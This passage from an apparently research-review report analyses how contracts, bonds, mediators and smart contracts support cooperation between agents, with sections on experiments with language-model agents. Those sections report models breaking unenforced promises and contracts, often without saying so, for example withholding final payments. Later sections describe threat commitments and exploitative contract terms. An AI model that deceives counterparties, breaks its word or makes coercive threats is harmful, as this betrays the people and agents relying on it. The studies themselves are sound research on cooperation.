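If both cooperate, no money changes hands. Each agent still has to lock up 1.5 beforehand, because a defector could otherwise refuse to pay, and someone has to report to the contract who defected. If a defector pays only 80% of the time, t has to exceed 1/0.8 = 1.25, just as with a bond. But the forfeited money goes to the other agent, which gives that agent a reason to make false accusations.

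Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) propose a simpler contract, in which each agent gives the others a fixed share, s, of its earnings. If the other agent cooperates, an agent earns 3(1 − s) by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the other agent defects, it earns 3s by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperation is therefore dominant once s is above one third. The agents only have to agree on one number, whereas payments for particular acts may need a rule for every combination of acts in every situation. Enforcing the contract requires knowing what each agent earned, but not who defected, and an agent could hide income. In some games with many players, agents would have to share almost everything.

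### Mediators

A mediator is a public program that makes moves for the players who delegate to it, and its choice depends on who has delegated. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it could cooperate for both agents if both delegate and, if only one does, defect for that agent.

If the column agent delegates, the row agent gets 2 by delegating, 1 by defecting on its own and 0 by cooperating on its own. If the column agent doesn't delegate, the mediator defects for the row agent, which gets the same payoff as if it had defected itself. Delegating is therefore never worse than defecting, and it is better when the column agent also delegates.

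The token-swap contract is close to a mediator because it trades only when it holds both tokens. A mediator needs no deposits and no judge, but it has to control the agents' moves. A payment contract can cover acts it doesn't control, as long as someone can report them.

Payments can also support deals that a mediator cannot. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one agent gets 0 if it helps and 1 if it doesn't, while its help can be worth 10 to the other agent. No mediator can make helping attractive, because the first agent always does better by not helping. If the other agent commits to paying 5 for the help, both end up with 5.

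A mediator that can depart from its published plan may do so for its own gain. Sun and colleagues give the example of an auction in which the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. If the bids are $90 and $70, an auctioneer that sees them can add a fake bid of $89 and collect $19 more. A fixed program prevents this only if its operator can neither change it nor feed it false bids.

### What contracts and mediators can sustain

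Tewolde and colleagues' main theorem applies to any game in which each player chooses once, at the same time as the others, from a finite list of moves. They prove that if every player strictly prefers a combination of moves to an equilibrium of the game, the players can get that combination's payoffs in a subgame perfect equilibrium when they have access to either contracts or mediators.

In their version, every player proposes a contract, the players vote, and the winning contract takes effect only if all of them accept it. The proof constructs a contract that works:

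1. Each player that makes its agreed move collects an amount M from every other player. M is larger than anything a player could gain by changing its move.
2. With n players, a player that keeps the agreement collects M(n − 1), and one that breaks it collects nothing. What a player owes depends only on the others' moves, so keeping the agreement is strictly dominant.
3. If everyone keeps the agreement, each player pays as much as it collects. The payments cancel, leaving the payoffs of the preferred combination.
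4. If the players choose another contract or anyone rejects this one, they all play the original equilibrium. Everyone likes that less, so nobody gains by blocking the contract.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this is the contract from the table with t = M. The proof for mediators is similar. The mediator makes the agreed moves if everyone delegates, and otherwise plays the original equilibrium for the players who delegated.

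The theorem doesn't guarantee cooperation, because it is also a subgame perfect equilibrium for every player to reject the contract and defect. If the column agent will reject the contract, the row agent's acceptance changes nothing, so the row agent may as well reject it too. This equilibrium looks fragile when only one contract is on offer, because an agent loses nothing by accepting and gains if the other agent also accepts. It is harder to dismiss when the agents disagree about which contract to sign.

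### Promises that take effect without consent

Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, study payments that a player can promise without anyone else's approval. The players simultaneously make binding announcements of what each will pay the others for each combination of moves. They then choose their moves.

Their main example is a Prisoner's Dilemma about a public good. Contributing costs an agent 5. The first contribution is worth 4 to each agent and the second is worth 3. If both contribute, each gets 4 + 3 − 5 = 2. If only one contributes, it gets 4 − 5 = −1 and the other agent gets 4.

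Promises to pay for contributions may not solve the problem, because an agent can gain by changing its promise. An agent gains 2 by not contributing when the other does. If each promises to pay the other 2 for contributing, neither gains by holding back. But if the column agent keeps that promise, the row agent does better by instead promising to pay the column agent 1.1 for every contribution either of them makes. The table gives the row agent's payoff first.

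| Who contributes | No promises | Each pays 2 for the other's contribution | Row agent switches its promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 1.8, 2.2 |
| Only the row agent | −1, 4 | 1, 2 | −0.1, 3.1 |
| Only the column agent | 4, −1 | 2, 1 | 2.9, 0.1 |
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

After the switch, the row agent does better by not contributing, whatever the column agent does, because its promise to pay if it contributes cancels much of the reward that the column agent had offered it. The column agent can foresee this and contributes alone, since it gets 0.1 by contributing and 0 otherwise. The row agent gets 2.9 instead of 2, but the total falls from 4 to 3.

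The column agent has the same opportunity. Each could secure nearly 3 by manipulating the game this way, but no outcome gives both that much. Jackson and Wilkie prove that the only equilibria in this example are inefficient and have the agents choosing their promises at random.

Whether unilateral promises fail depends on the payoffs. When only one agent contributes in the public-goods game, the two have a total of 3 to divide. The contributor would otherwise get 0, so the manipulator can keep almost all of it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a defector and a cooperator also have 3 to divide, but the cooperator could get 1 by defecting. The manipulator can therefore keep at most 2, which it would get from mutual cooperation anyway. If each agent promises to pay the other 1.5 whenever it defects and the other cooperates, neither gains by changing its promise. Tewolde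 and colleagues' summary of Jackson and Wilkie, that unilateral payments won't achieve cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, is therefore too broad. But this case is borderline, since raising the payoff for defecting against a cooperator from 3 to 3.5 would make the promises unstable.

Unilateral payments can even lead to a worse outcome in a game that already has an efficient equilibrium. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) gives an example with two drivers heading towards each other. The best outcome overall is for the first to swerve and get 1 while the second goes straight and gets 2. If only the second swerves, the first gets 2 and the second gets 0. The first driver can promise to pay the second 20 if the first swerves and the second doesn't. Going straight is then the first driver's best move whatever the second does, so the second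 has to swerve and the first never has to pay.

### Requiring consent

Geffner and colleagues consider a rule that lets any player cancel all the promises before play begins. In the public-goods game, the agents could then plan to promise 2 each, and to cancel all the promises and contribute nothing if either agent promises anything else. An agent that tried the manipulation would get 0 instead of 2.9, so it would keep to the plan.

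The threat to cancel is credible because each agent expects the other to cancel, so its own vote would make no difference. If the column agent thought its vote would decide the outcome, it would accept 0.1 rather than cancel and get 0. Requiring consent therefore makes the efficient outcome possible but does not guarantee it.

Geffner and colleagues think this power to cancel is unrealistic in most settings, because it lets players void each other's binding contracts. A smart contract could give agents this power by ignoring every promise until all of them had signed. But an agent could still make a unilateral promise through a second contract, so the rule works only if it covers every payment that might affect the game.

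Their alternative is to build up the promises in small steps. In each round, players can add payments only up to a fixed limit, and the next round takes place only if everyone agrees. For example, in a game where each player chooses A or B, each gets 0 if both choose A and −2 if they choose differently. If both choose B, the first player gets 10 and the second gets −3. They would then have a total of 7 to share, but a single large promise won't lead them to both choose B. Once the first player has committed to B, the second would get −2 by choosing A, so the first only has to raise the second's payoff from −3 to −2. That would leave the second player worse off than if both had chosen A.

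If promises can grow by at most 1 unit per round, the first player promises one more unit in each of six rounds, to be paid if both choose B. This changes the payoffs when both choose B from 10 and −3 to 4 and 3. If either player departs from the plan, the promises stop and both choose A. The limit keeps this fallback stable because a player that switched from A to B on its own would lose 2, and a promise of 1 is too small to make up for that.

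Geffner and colleagues prove that, apart from some degenerate cases, players can use small steps to reach any division of the highest possible total payoff that leaves every player better off than in the original equilibrium. Each step on a blockchain would need its own transactions, so a low limit could make the process slow and expensive.

Voluntary contracts work less well in larger groups. Paltseva and Ellingsen, in *Confining the Coase Theorem*, find that contract negotiations between two players lead to efficient outcomes, but with three or more, voluntary participation can make every equilibrium they consider inefficient. For example, if three agents use the same dataset, one may stay out of the negotiations and hope that the other two will pay to clean it. A contract that takes effect only if all three sign removes this temptation, provided the other two would really leave the dataset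 dirty if the third refused.

### Contracts in reinforcement learning

Researchers tested contracts on agents trained by reinforcement learning, which learn by trial and error from numerical rewards, before testing them on language models. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) let one agent propose a contract and the others accept or reject it. If they accepted, the contract transferred rewards among all the agents during the game.

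The researchers tested groups of two, four and eight agents in five environments. They compared contracts to selfish training, voluntary gifts, and a single controller that learned to make every agent's moves. Ordinary training sometimes failed to find good contracts in the more complicated environments, so the researchers developed a two-stage method. Agents first learned to play under randomly chosen contracts, then learned which contracts to propose and accept.

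| Environment | Conflict | Contract | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Each agent gains by defecting | Defectors pay the others | Highest possible total reward for all group sizes |
| Public Goods | Each agent gains by letting others invest | Agents pay for what they don't invest | Much better than selfish training, but the two-stage method did worse than the single controller |
| Harvest | Picking too many apples slows regrowth | Agents pay for picking where apples are sparse | Two-stage method at least matched the single controller, except with two agents |
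| Cleanup | Apples grow only if someone cleans a river | Others pay for each piece of waste removed | Two-stage method beat the single controller |
| Emergency Merge | Cars ahead of an ambulance delay it | Ambulance pays cars that let it pass | About as good as the single controller and better than selfish training |

With two agents in Harvest, there were enough apples for both, and selfish training did best. The single controller was an imperfect benchmark because it had to search through every combination of the agents' moves and often learned poorly.

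In the Public Goods game, the charge needed to make agents invest fully grows with the size of the group. Each unit invested returns 1.2 units, shared equally among the agents. With two agents, an investor gets back 0.6 and loses 0.4, so a charge above 0.4 for each unit withheld makes full investment the best choice. With eight agents, the investor gets back only 0.15, so the charge has to exceed 0.85.

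Voluntary gifts did much less than contracts to increase cooperation. Once an agent has cooperated, a selfish partner has no reason to reward it.

These experiments made contracting easier than it would be in practice. The researchers designed a suitable type of contract for each environment, and the agents chose only the size of the payment. The software also transferred the rewards automatically, so no agent could break a contract or dispute what had happened.

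### Who gets the gain

Christoffersen and colleagues also prove that if one agent makes all the proposals and can choose any terms, every subgame perfect equilibrium maximizes the total reward. This result is stronger than Tewolde and colleagues' theorem, which allows bad equilibria. However, the proof assumes that each agent accepts whenever it would gain from the contract, as if its answer alone decided whether the contract took effect.

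The proof also implies that the proposer takes almost the entire gain. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the row agent could propose a penalty of 1.5 for defecting, plus a signing fee of 0.99 from the column agent. Both would then cooperate, leaving the row agent with 2.99 and the column agent with 1.01. The column agent accepts because it would get only 1 without a contract. In general, the proposer can get almost the highest possible total minus what the others would get without a contract, which here is 4 − 1 = 3.

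This unequal split comes from the proof, although Sun and colleagues cite it as something that agents have learned to do. The experiments measured total reward, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma the contracts had no signing fee, so agents that all cooperated earned the same. Sun and colleagues' wider concern is still reasonable. If proposing is so profitable, agents will compete to do it, for instance by flooding a network so that rival proposals don't arrive.

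Letting several agents propose contracts doesn't solve the problem. Christoffersen and colleagues show that total reward can then fall, because an agent may use an early contract to improve its position before another agent's turn to propose. They suggest limiting the size of transfers, which prevents extreme splits but may rule out some efficient contracts. Geffner and colleagues suggest a default division, such as equal shares, that applies when the players have no explicit agreement.

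Predictor-dependent reasoning could also help agents choose a contract. Geffner and colleagues mention evidential decision theory as one explanation for why players might settle on efficient outcomes. Suppose two copies of the same model propose contracts simultaneously, and a contract takes effect only if the proposals match. If each demands 2.99 for itself, no contract takes effect and each gets 1. A predictor-dependent reasoner expects its twin to propose the same kind of split, so it proposes an equal one and both get 2. A causal reasoner would also propose an equal split if it expected its twin to do so, but its reasoning alone gives it no reason to expect this.

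## What language-model agents do when they can sign contracts

Language-model agents often break promises that nothing enforces. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine frontier models in six one-shot games in which agents announced a move and could then make a different one. The models departed from their announcements in about 57% of scenarios, and most of the models did so without mentioning that they were breaking a promise. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separated three models' private plans from their public announcements. When an agent broke its word, it had usually planned to. Some models treated announcements as binding and others did not, which produced payoff gaps that appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten.

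A detailed contract doesn't fix this by itself. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) simulates a catering business in which a customer and a supplier agree on a contract in ordinary language, then take turns paying and delivering over 11 weeks. Nothing enforces the contract. The researchers told Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol to maximize their own payoffs, and paired each with a program that kept to the contract until the model broke it.

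As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract first in 90% of games, typically by withholding the last payment once it had all the goods. As suppliers, the three models broke it first in 16% to 42% of games. One Claude Opus 5 supplier delivered until the remaining payments no longer covered its costs, then stopped. Breaches were just as common when the contract was easy to keep. Telling the models not to break the contract first, or telling them that the parties would deal with each other again, cut the rate to between 3% and 13%, but the models also earned less.

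Escrow would prevent the customer's usual breach, because the last payment would already be held in the contract. To protect against a supplier that stops delivering, the contract would also need to require a bond from the supplier in advance. The other experiments in this section give agents contracts that software enforces.

### The first experiments with enforced contracts

In an early test, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2024, *Get It Cooperating*) offered language models, mainly GPT-4, the contracts that Christoffersen and colleagues had used in reinforcement learning. As in that earlier work, the agents chose only the size of the payment. Flashbots, which studies how transactions are ordered on Ethereum, funded the test.

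In a Prisoner's Dilemma given to GPT-4, two coconut sellers each chose a high or low price. If both chose low, each earned $20, and if both chose high, each earned $10. If only one chose high, that seller earned $30 and the other earned nothing. In a sample transcript, GPT-4 proposed a contract requiring a seller who set a high price to pay the other $15. This is a good contract because any payment above $10 makes the low price the better choice. But GPT-4 also decided to set a low price if the other seller rejected the contract, which would earn it $10 less than a high price whatever the other seller did.

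With contracts, the GPT-4 agents soon settled on mutual cooperation. Yan and colleagues report that total earnings tripled, although under the payoffs in the transcript they could at most double. In a public-goods game, the agents contributed the full amount in 80% of runs. In one of the other runs, an agent refused to sign and contributed nothing, and the rest began to copy it.

The results were weaker in Harvest, where picking too many apples slows their regrowth. Contracts raised the total reward by 33%, and the apples lasted an average of 18 rounds instead of 13. GPT-4 agents several times proposed or accepted contracts that restricted picking, then picked the apples anyway and paid the penalty. According to Flashbots' *FRP-38*, the funder's summary of the project, these agents agreed to such limits even when there were plenty of apples around them. Agents based on GPT-3 and Claude rarely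 had this problem, because they turned down more contracts.

An agent that plans ahead would either keep such a contract or refuse to sign it. The GPT-4 agents seem to have signed because the contract sounded cooperative, without working out what they would want to do next, and were then penalized for breaking it. Giving agents more freedom over the terms, such as which agents to include and how long a contract should last, also made them play worse. The study was small, with ten runs of each simple game and five of each version of Harvest, and its models are now very old.

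### Contracts compared with other ways to cooperate

Tewolde and colleagues compared contracts with mediators, repeated play and reputation. They used six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. The prompts told each agent to maximize its own points in four games:

- The Prisoner's Dilemma had the same payoffs as the table at the start of this report.
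- In the Traveler's Dilemma, two agents each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, each agent gets that many points. Otherwise, the agent with the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other gets it minus 2. Each therefore has a reason to undercut the other until both name 2.
- In the trust game, one agent decides whether to invest more with another, which decides whether to share the returns. Each gets 10 if both cooperate and 4 if neither does.
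- In the public-goods game, three agents each decide whether to contribute 1 point. Each contribution gives all three agents half a point.

The agents proposed contracts, voted on them and then chose whether to sign the winning contract, as in the researchers' theorem. Each proposal specified a payment for every possible move. Agents could vote for as many proposals as they liked, and software broke ties at random.

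The agents chose a mediator by the same kind of vote. Each proposal specified the move the mediator would make for the agents that delegated to it, depending on how many did.

In repeated play, the same agents had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round and could see the last three rounds. In the reputation setting, agents changed partners each round and could see their new partner's record. In a fuller version, they could also see the records of that partner's earlier partners.

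The researchers tested every combination of models three times in each game, with a slightly different arrangement for reputation. This produced more than 50,000 decisions. The table shows average payoffs, rescaled so that universal defection is 0 and full cooperation is 1.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust | Public goods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
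| Reputation, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Reputation, simpler record | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Repeated play | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o nearly always defected. This is weak evidence about predictor-dependent reasoning, because the prompts called the partner only "another player" and did not indicate when it was a copy of the agent.

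Contracts had the highest average, but nearly all of their lead over mediators came from the public-goods game. In the other three games, contracts and mediators did about equally well, and repeated play did best in the trust game. Tewolde and colleagues prove that contracts, mediators and repeated play can all support full cooperation, so the differences reflect how well the models used each one. For example, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to a good mediator. Once a contract was in force, agents needed simpler reasoning to choose a move.

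Contracts worked less well in the stag hunt, a game in which each agent wants to cooperate as long as it expects the other to do the same. Agents averaged 4.3 out of 5 points with contracts and at least 4.7 with every other mechanism. The two weakest models did particularly badly with contracts, perhaps because the contracts complicated a fairly simple game.

### Good and bad contracts

In the public-goods game, 94% of proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the others did, as did 81% in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the trust game, Claude's proposals made cooperation stable 83% of the time, but the other models' proposals did so only 50% to 67% of the time. The trust game may have been harder partly because it requires larger payments. An agent that keeps all the returns gains 10, so the contract has to pay at least 10 for cooperating, compared with 1 in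 the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Voting made up for many of the bad proposals because the agents needed only one good proposal. In most games, at least one proposal won every agent's approval 70% to 90% of the time, and agents signed the winning contract even more often.

Some models gained more from contracts than others. On the same scale, average payoffs ranged from 0.45 for GPT-4o to 1.14 for Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning. A model can score above 1 because contracts can transfer other agents' points to it.

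Claude scored only 0.56, and Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. In the public-goods game, it averaged 0.85 points with contracts and 1.04 without them, while Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78 with contracts, more than the 1.5 it would get from full cooperation. Claude's average is very uncertain (plus or minus 0.62), so a few lopsided contracts may account for its losses. Even so, an agent that signs or plays badly can end up worse off because the contract is enforced, as happened to the GPT-4 agents in Harvest.

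### What selection does to the results

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users switched to the models that earned the most. The simulation began with equal numbers of each model. Over 1,000 steps, models that did well against the current population became more common and the others rarer.

Without a mechanism, selection reduced the average payoff from 0.07 to 0.02, because it removed the more cooperative agents, such as GPT-4o. With contracts, mediators or repeated play, selection raised the average to at least 0.99. Agents that misplayed under these mechanisms earned less and became rare, so the remaining agents mostly met partners that cooperated. In one simulation of the public-goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B started with the second-highest payoff but finished with the second-lowest as the mix of partners changed.

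This simulation only changed how much weight each pairing received, and the models didn't learn during it. It suggests that users who chose the most profitable of these six models would end up with ones that cooperate under contracts. It doesn't show what would happen if developers trained models to earn as much as possible, since those models might learn to propose exploitative contracts or find loopholes.

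Enforcement in CoopEval was also perfect and free. Software monitored every move and transferred the points, so agents didn't have to lock up money, pay fees or persuade an evaluator. The games could be described in a few lines, and only points were at stake. The results are good evidence that language models can recognize and use a suitable contract under these conditions, but much weaker evidence about a contract for a translation, where the client and the provider may disagree about whether the work is good.

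### Contracts in code and in ordinary language

In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), agents had to work out for themselves where they would need help. They played a board game, CT-Bench, on a 4-by-4 grid. Two players, Red and Blue, start in one corner and try to reach the opposite one. Moving onto a square uses up a chip of that square's color. Red starts with 14 red chips and Blue with 14 blue ones, and each also has two green chips. A player that reaches the opposite corner gets 20 points plus 5 for every chip it has left, and a player that doesn't gets nothing.

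The researchers used 80 boards. On 20 of them, both players could finish alone. On another 20, each needed two chips from the other. On the remaining 40, Red could finish alone but Blue needed Red's help.

In the main version, a player can promise to pay for one of the other's later moves and then refuse. For instance, Red may pay for Blue's move onto a red square in return for Blue's promise to pay for Red's move onto a blue square. Once Blue no longer needs Red, it has no selfish reason to keep that promise. Without contracts, players broke an average of 32% of their promises, ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen3-30B.

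Wyse and colleagues tested three types of contract, which the players negotiated before they started moving:

1. In a code contract, the players agree who will pay for which squares. Another model turns the agreement into a structured list, and both players have to approve it. The game then transfers the chips automatically. A player that has run out of the chips it owes gets a score of 0.
2. In an ordinary-language contract, the players also negotiate over squares, but nobody turns the agreement into a list. A judge model rereads the whole negotiation before each move and decides whether the agreement covers it. If so, the game transfers the chip.
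3. In a points contract, each player can promise the other up to 20 of its points if it reaches the goal. The other player then has a reason to help it finish. The game makes these payments automatically too.

The researchers tested Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1, two Llama 4 models and two Qwen3 models, each playing against a copy of itself. They told the agents to be selfish. The table gives joint rewards as a share of the highest possible total. The last column comes from a version of the game in which players swap chips immediately, so neither has to trust the other to hand over chips later.

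| Contract | Joint reward, breakable promises | Both finished, breakable promises | Joint reward, immediate swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 60% | 0.81 |
| Points | 0.78 | 62% | 0.82 |
| Code | 0.89 | 79% | 0.84 |
| Ordinary language | 0.75 | 57% | 0.73 |

Code contracts raised the joint reward by 0.12 when players could break their promises, but by only 0.03 when they could swap chips immediately. The difference is expected, since an immediate swap leaves much less need for commitment.

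The benefit of a contract also depended on the partner. In a separate test on boards where each player needed the other, GPT-4.1 averaged at most about 3 points against Qwen3-30B without a contract, because Qwen rarely kept its promises and often refused to trade. With a code contract, GPT-4.1 averaged about 50. Haiku kept all 81 of its promises to GPT-4.1 without a contract, and adding a code contract lowered GPT-4.1's average from about 70 points to 60.

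### Why ordinary language did worse

On boards where each player needed the other, both players finished 61% of the time without a contract. The rate rose to 79% with code contracts but fell to 46% with ordinary-language contracts.

Both types of contract covered roughly 1.3 squares per player. Each player needed help with two, so the players usually had to arrange more help during the game. Players with code contracts proposed an average of 3.0 further deals per game and accepted 1.4, while those with ordinary-language contracts proposed 1.4 and accepted 0.7.

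Wyse and colleagues think that the agents relied too heavily on the ordinary-language agreement. When agents explained why they had declined a further deal, they cited the existing contract 94% of the time if it was in ordinary language and 74% of the time if it was in code. An agent that wrongly believes it has all the help it needs may get stuck one square from the goal.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment changed more than the language. Under a code contract, both players approved an explicit list of squares and could consult it throughout the game, whereas under an ordinary-language contract they had only the negotiation, which might contain several rejected offers. A short list in plain English might have worked just as well as code.

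Errors by the judge are a less likely explanation. Of the 1,155 moves it approved under ordinary-language contracts, only three were mistakes. However, this check doesn't count cases where the judge wrongly refused to apply a contract, which would also have left players stuck.

The study ran each model only once on each board with each type of contract, except for GPT-4.1, which played five times. The percentages for boards where each player needed the other are based on only about 120 combinations of model and board. Using five runs instead of one for GPT-4.1 changed how often both players finished with ordinary-language contracts by 10 percentage points, but the ranking of the contracts stayed the same. The models are also old, and newer ones may keep better track of what they have agreed to.

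### Who gained on unequal boards

On half of the boards, Red could finish without help but Blue could not. Code contracts raised Blue's average reward on these boards by 68% but did not significantly change Red's. In about half of these contracts, each player paid for the same number of squares, even though Red could have asked for more.

Red therefore bargained poorly, given that the researchers had told it to be selfish and cooperate only if it gained. Both players earned more than they could have alone in only 6% of these games with code contracts, and in none without contracts. A better negotiator in Red's position would demand more or refuse to sign, so Blue's gains might shrink as models improve.

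Points contracts let Blue offer points directly in exchange for help, and they produced much more unequal deals. In one negotiation between two copies of GPT-4.1, Red first demanded all 20 of Blue's points for finishing, then settled for 18 and promised nothing in return. On unequal boards, GPT-4.1 secured a net promise of 12.9 points as Red when both players could see each other's position, chips and best path, but only 5.1 when neither could. An agent that proves too much about its own situation may therefore get worse contract terms.

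### Terms that the other side can escape

The most recent of these experiments used much stronger models. In *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol trade a piece of equipment. The seller can spend $8,000 adapting it to the buyer's needs, which raises its value to the buyer from $10,000 to $22,000. Nobody else wants the equipment, so once the seller has spent the money, the buyer can offer almost nothing and the seller still does better by accepting than by refusing. A seller that foresees this won't adapt the equipment. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

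An option contract can solve this problem. Suppose the buyer can buy the equipment only at a price of $15,000. It will buy only if the seller has adapted the equipment, so the seller adapts it and makes $7,000. If the buyer can let the option lapse and then make a lower offer, the original problem returns.

People behave somewhat differently. The table compares the agents with people in an earlier lab experiment by Hoppe and Schmitz, which had the same structure but used amounts in euros.

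| Contract | People: seller adapted | AI agents: seller adapted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5% | 0% |
| Option, with no other sale allowed | 90.9% | 100% |
| Option that the buyer can replace with a lower offer | 67.2% | 0% |

The agents played 288 games under each of these rules, and every seller did what backward induction recommends. One seller explained that the buyer would gain more by declining the option and offering about zero whether or not the seller adapted the equipment. Buyer agents confirmed this expectation when the researchers asked them separately what they would offer for adapted equipment. None offered more than $1,000 at the original prices.

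The results could reflect memory of a textbook example, so the researchers also changed the numbers. When the option price was so low that the buyer would purchase even the unadapted equipment, no seller adapted it. In another experiment, they removed the instruction to maximize profit and no longer asked sellers to predict their revenue. Sellers still adapted the equipment in every game with the strict option and in none with the escapable option or without a contract.

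For these agents, a contract is useful only if it changes what the other side will want to do later. A smart contract can have unchangeable terms, but that alone doesn't create a strict option. If the seller still has the equipment after the option lapses, the two agents can sign a second contract at a lower price. To prevent this, the first contract would have to control who can own the equipment, which is much easier for a token than for a machine.

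The experiment also assigned the contract instead of letting the agents choose one, and both earned nothing if either refused to take part. This setup hides a conflict over the price. With the strict option, the buyer gains $22,000 − $15,000 = $7,000. Without a contract, it can get the unadapted equipment for almost nothing and gain about $10,000, so it would prefer no contract. At an option price of $11,000, both sides would earn more than they would without a contract, with $11,000 going to the buyer and $3,000 to the seller.

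## Threats and the advantage of committing first

A bond can make a threat as believable as a promise. Suppose two agents share an account holding $1,000, which pays out only if both sign. They would normally take $500 each. But one of them posts a $900 bond that it forfeits if it signs for a share below $900, and shows the contract to the other agent. Like the seller facing the house buyer's bet in Schelling's example, the other agent can now take the remaining $100 or get nothing.

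Dafoe and colleagues note that conditional commitments are powerful because they can support precise promises or threats. Threats can also cost less than promises. The hitchhiker has to pay $1,000 to keep its promise, but an agent whose threat works never has to carry it out and gets its whole bond back.

### The coin game

In *Stackelberg Attacks* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023), one player holds a coin and can keep it or hand it over. Whoever ends up with the coin gets 1, and the other player gets 0. But if the holder keeps it, the other player can set off a doomsday machine that ruins them both.

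Without contracts, the threat is not credible. Once the holder has kept the coin, the threatener gets 0 by doing nothing and is ruined by setting off the machine. The holder can foresee this and keeps the coin, so the threatener gets 0 and the holder gets 1.

Now suppose the threatener can deploy a contract that sets off the machine automatically if the holder keeps the coin. The holder gets 0 by handing the coin over and is ruined by keeping it, so it hands the coin over and the payoffs become (1, 0).

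The holder can defend itself by committing first to keep the coin whatever happens. A threatener that sees this commitment would only ruin itself by making the threat. The outcome therefore depends on who commits first.

| Who can deploy a contract | Threatener's payoff | Holder's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 1 |
| Only the threatener | 1 | 0 |
| The holder, then the threatener | 0 | 1 |
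| The threatener, then the holder | 1 | 0 |

### Contracts as cuts in a game tree

*Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) gives a general model of such games. A game is a tree in which each branching point belongs to a player, each branch is a move, and each ending lists the payoffs. A player who deploys a contract cuts off some of its own branches, but it must leave at least one move at each of its branching points. If it can't tell two points apart during play, it has to cut the same branches from both.

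In the coin game, the threatener has one branching point with two moves, "set off the machine" and "do nothing". The threatener can cut either move or neither, and only cutting "do nothing" changes what the holder does. To solve a game with a contract, Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach make a copy of the tree for each possible cut, including no cut. They join the copies with a new opening move, in which the player picks a copy, and then use backward induction.

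When one player has a contract, the result is a Stackelberg equilibrium, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 described a dominant firm that commits to a strategy before its rival responds. When two players have contracts, the one deployed first can depend on the other. This gives a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader announces how it will respond to each commitment the follower might make. The leader can then punish the follower for making a commitment the leader doesn't want.

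These games quickly become hard to solve. A player with 40 two-way decisions has 3^40, or about 10^19, possible cuts, and each further contract multiplies the possibilities. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach prove that finding the subgame perfect equilibrium is PSPACE-hard if the number of contracts is unlimited, so it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists think that no fast method exists for PSPACE-hard problems.

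One proof turns a logical formula into a game. Players take turns fixing the formula's variables by cutting branches of the game tree, and some want the formula to be true while others want it to be false. Determining which side wins is a standard hard problem, so solving the game is at least as hard.

When only two players have contracts and everyone can see every move, a fast method can find the endings that the first player can bring about. It works up from the endings of the game tree and keeps a list. It adds an ending only if the first player has a threat that the second player likes even less. For a tree with 1,000 points, 500 of them endings, this takes on the order of 500,000 steps. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach suspect that a third contract is enough to make the problem hard.

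This difficulty gives agents little protection, because an attacker needs to find only one profitable threat, while a contract's designer has to rule out all of them.

### Which contracts withstand threats

Landis and Schwartzbach call a game Stackelberg resilient if its equilibrium payoffs stay the same when every player can deploy a contract, in any order. They require this for every order because the blockchain, not the players, determines the contracts' order. They also prove that a resilient game stays resilient if fewer players have contracts, so giving another player a contract cannot make a vulnerable game resilient.

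They tested two of the escrow contracts described earlier. One is resilient, but the contract for selling files is not. In the earlier example, the file costs $100 and is worth $150 to the buyer, and the deposits are $20. The seller commits to sending the wrong file unless the buyer binds itself to complain even if it receives the right one. The buyer complies because it still gains $30 after losing its deposit, whereas refusing would get it only a refund.

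This attack costs the buyer $20 but earns the seller nothing extra. It works only if, as Landis and Schwartzbach assume, a player with nothing to gain or lose prefers to hurt the other. Deposits above $50 would also defeat it, because the buyer would then prefer the refund. In the original contract, however, the seller could threaten to send garbage. Landis and Schwartzbach conclude that this threat works with deposits of any size, although a buyer that accepted the garbage to limit its loss to $100 would resist the threat once deposits exceeded $150.

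The contract with an arbiter is resilient. In the earlier example, with a $100 wager and a 10% error rate, a seller that provoked a false complaint and contested it would average $80, less than the $100 it gets when the buyer accepts. If the seller instead shipped nothing and bound itself to contest every complaint, the buyer would still complain, because it would lose an average of $20 by complaining and $100 by accepting.

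### An auction attack

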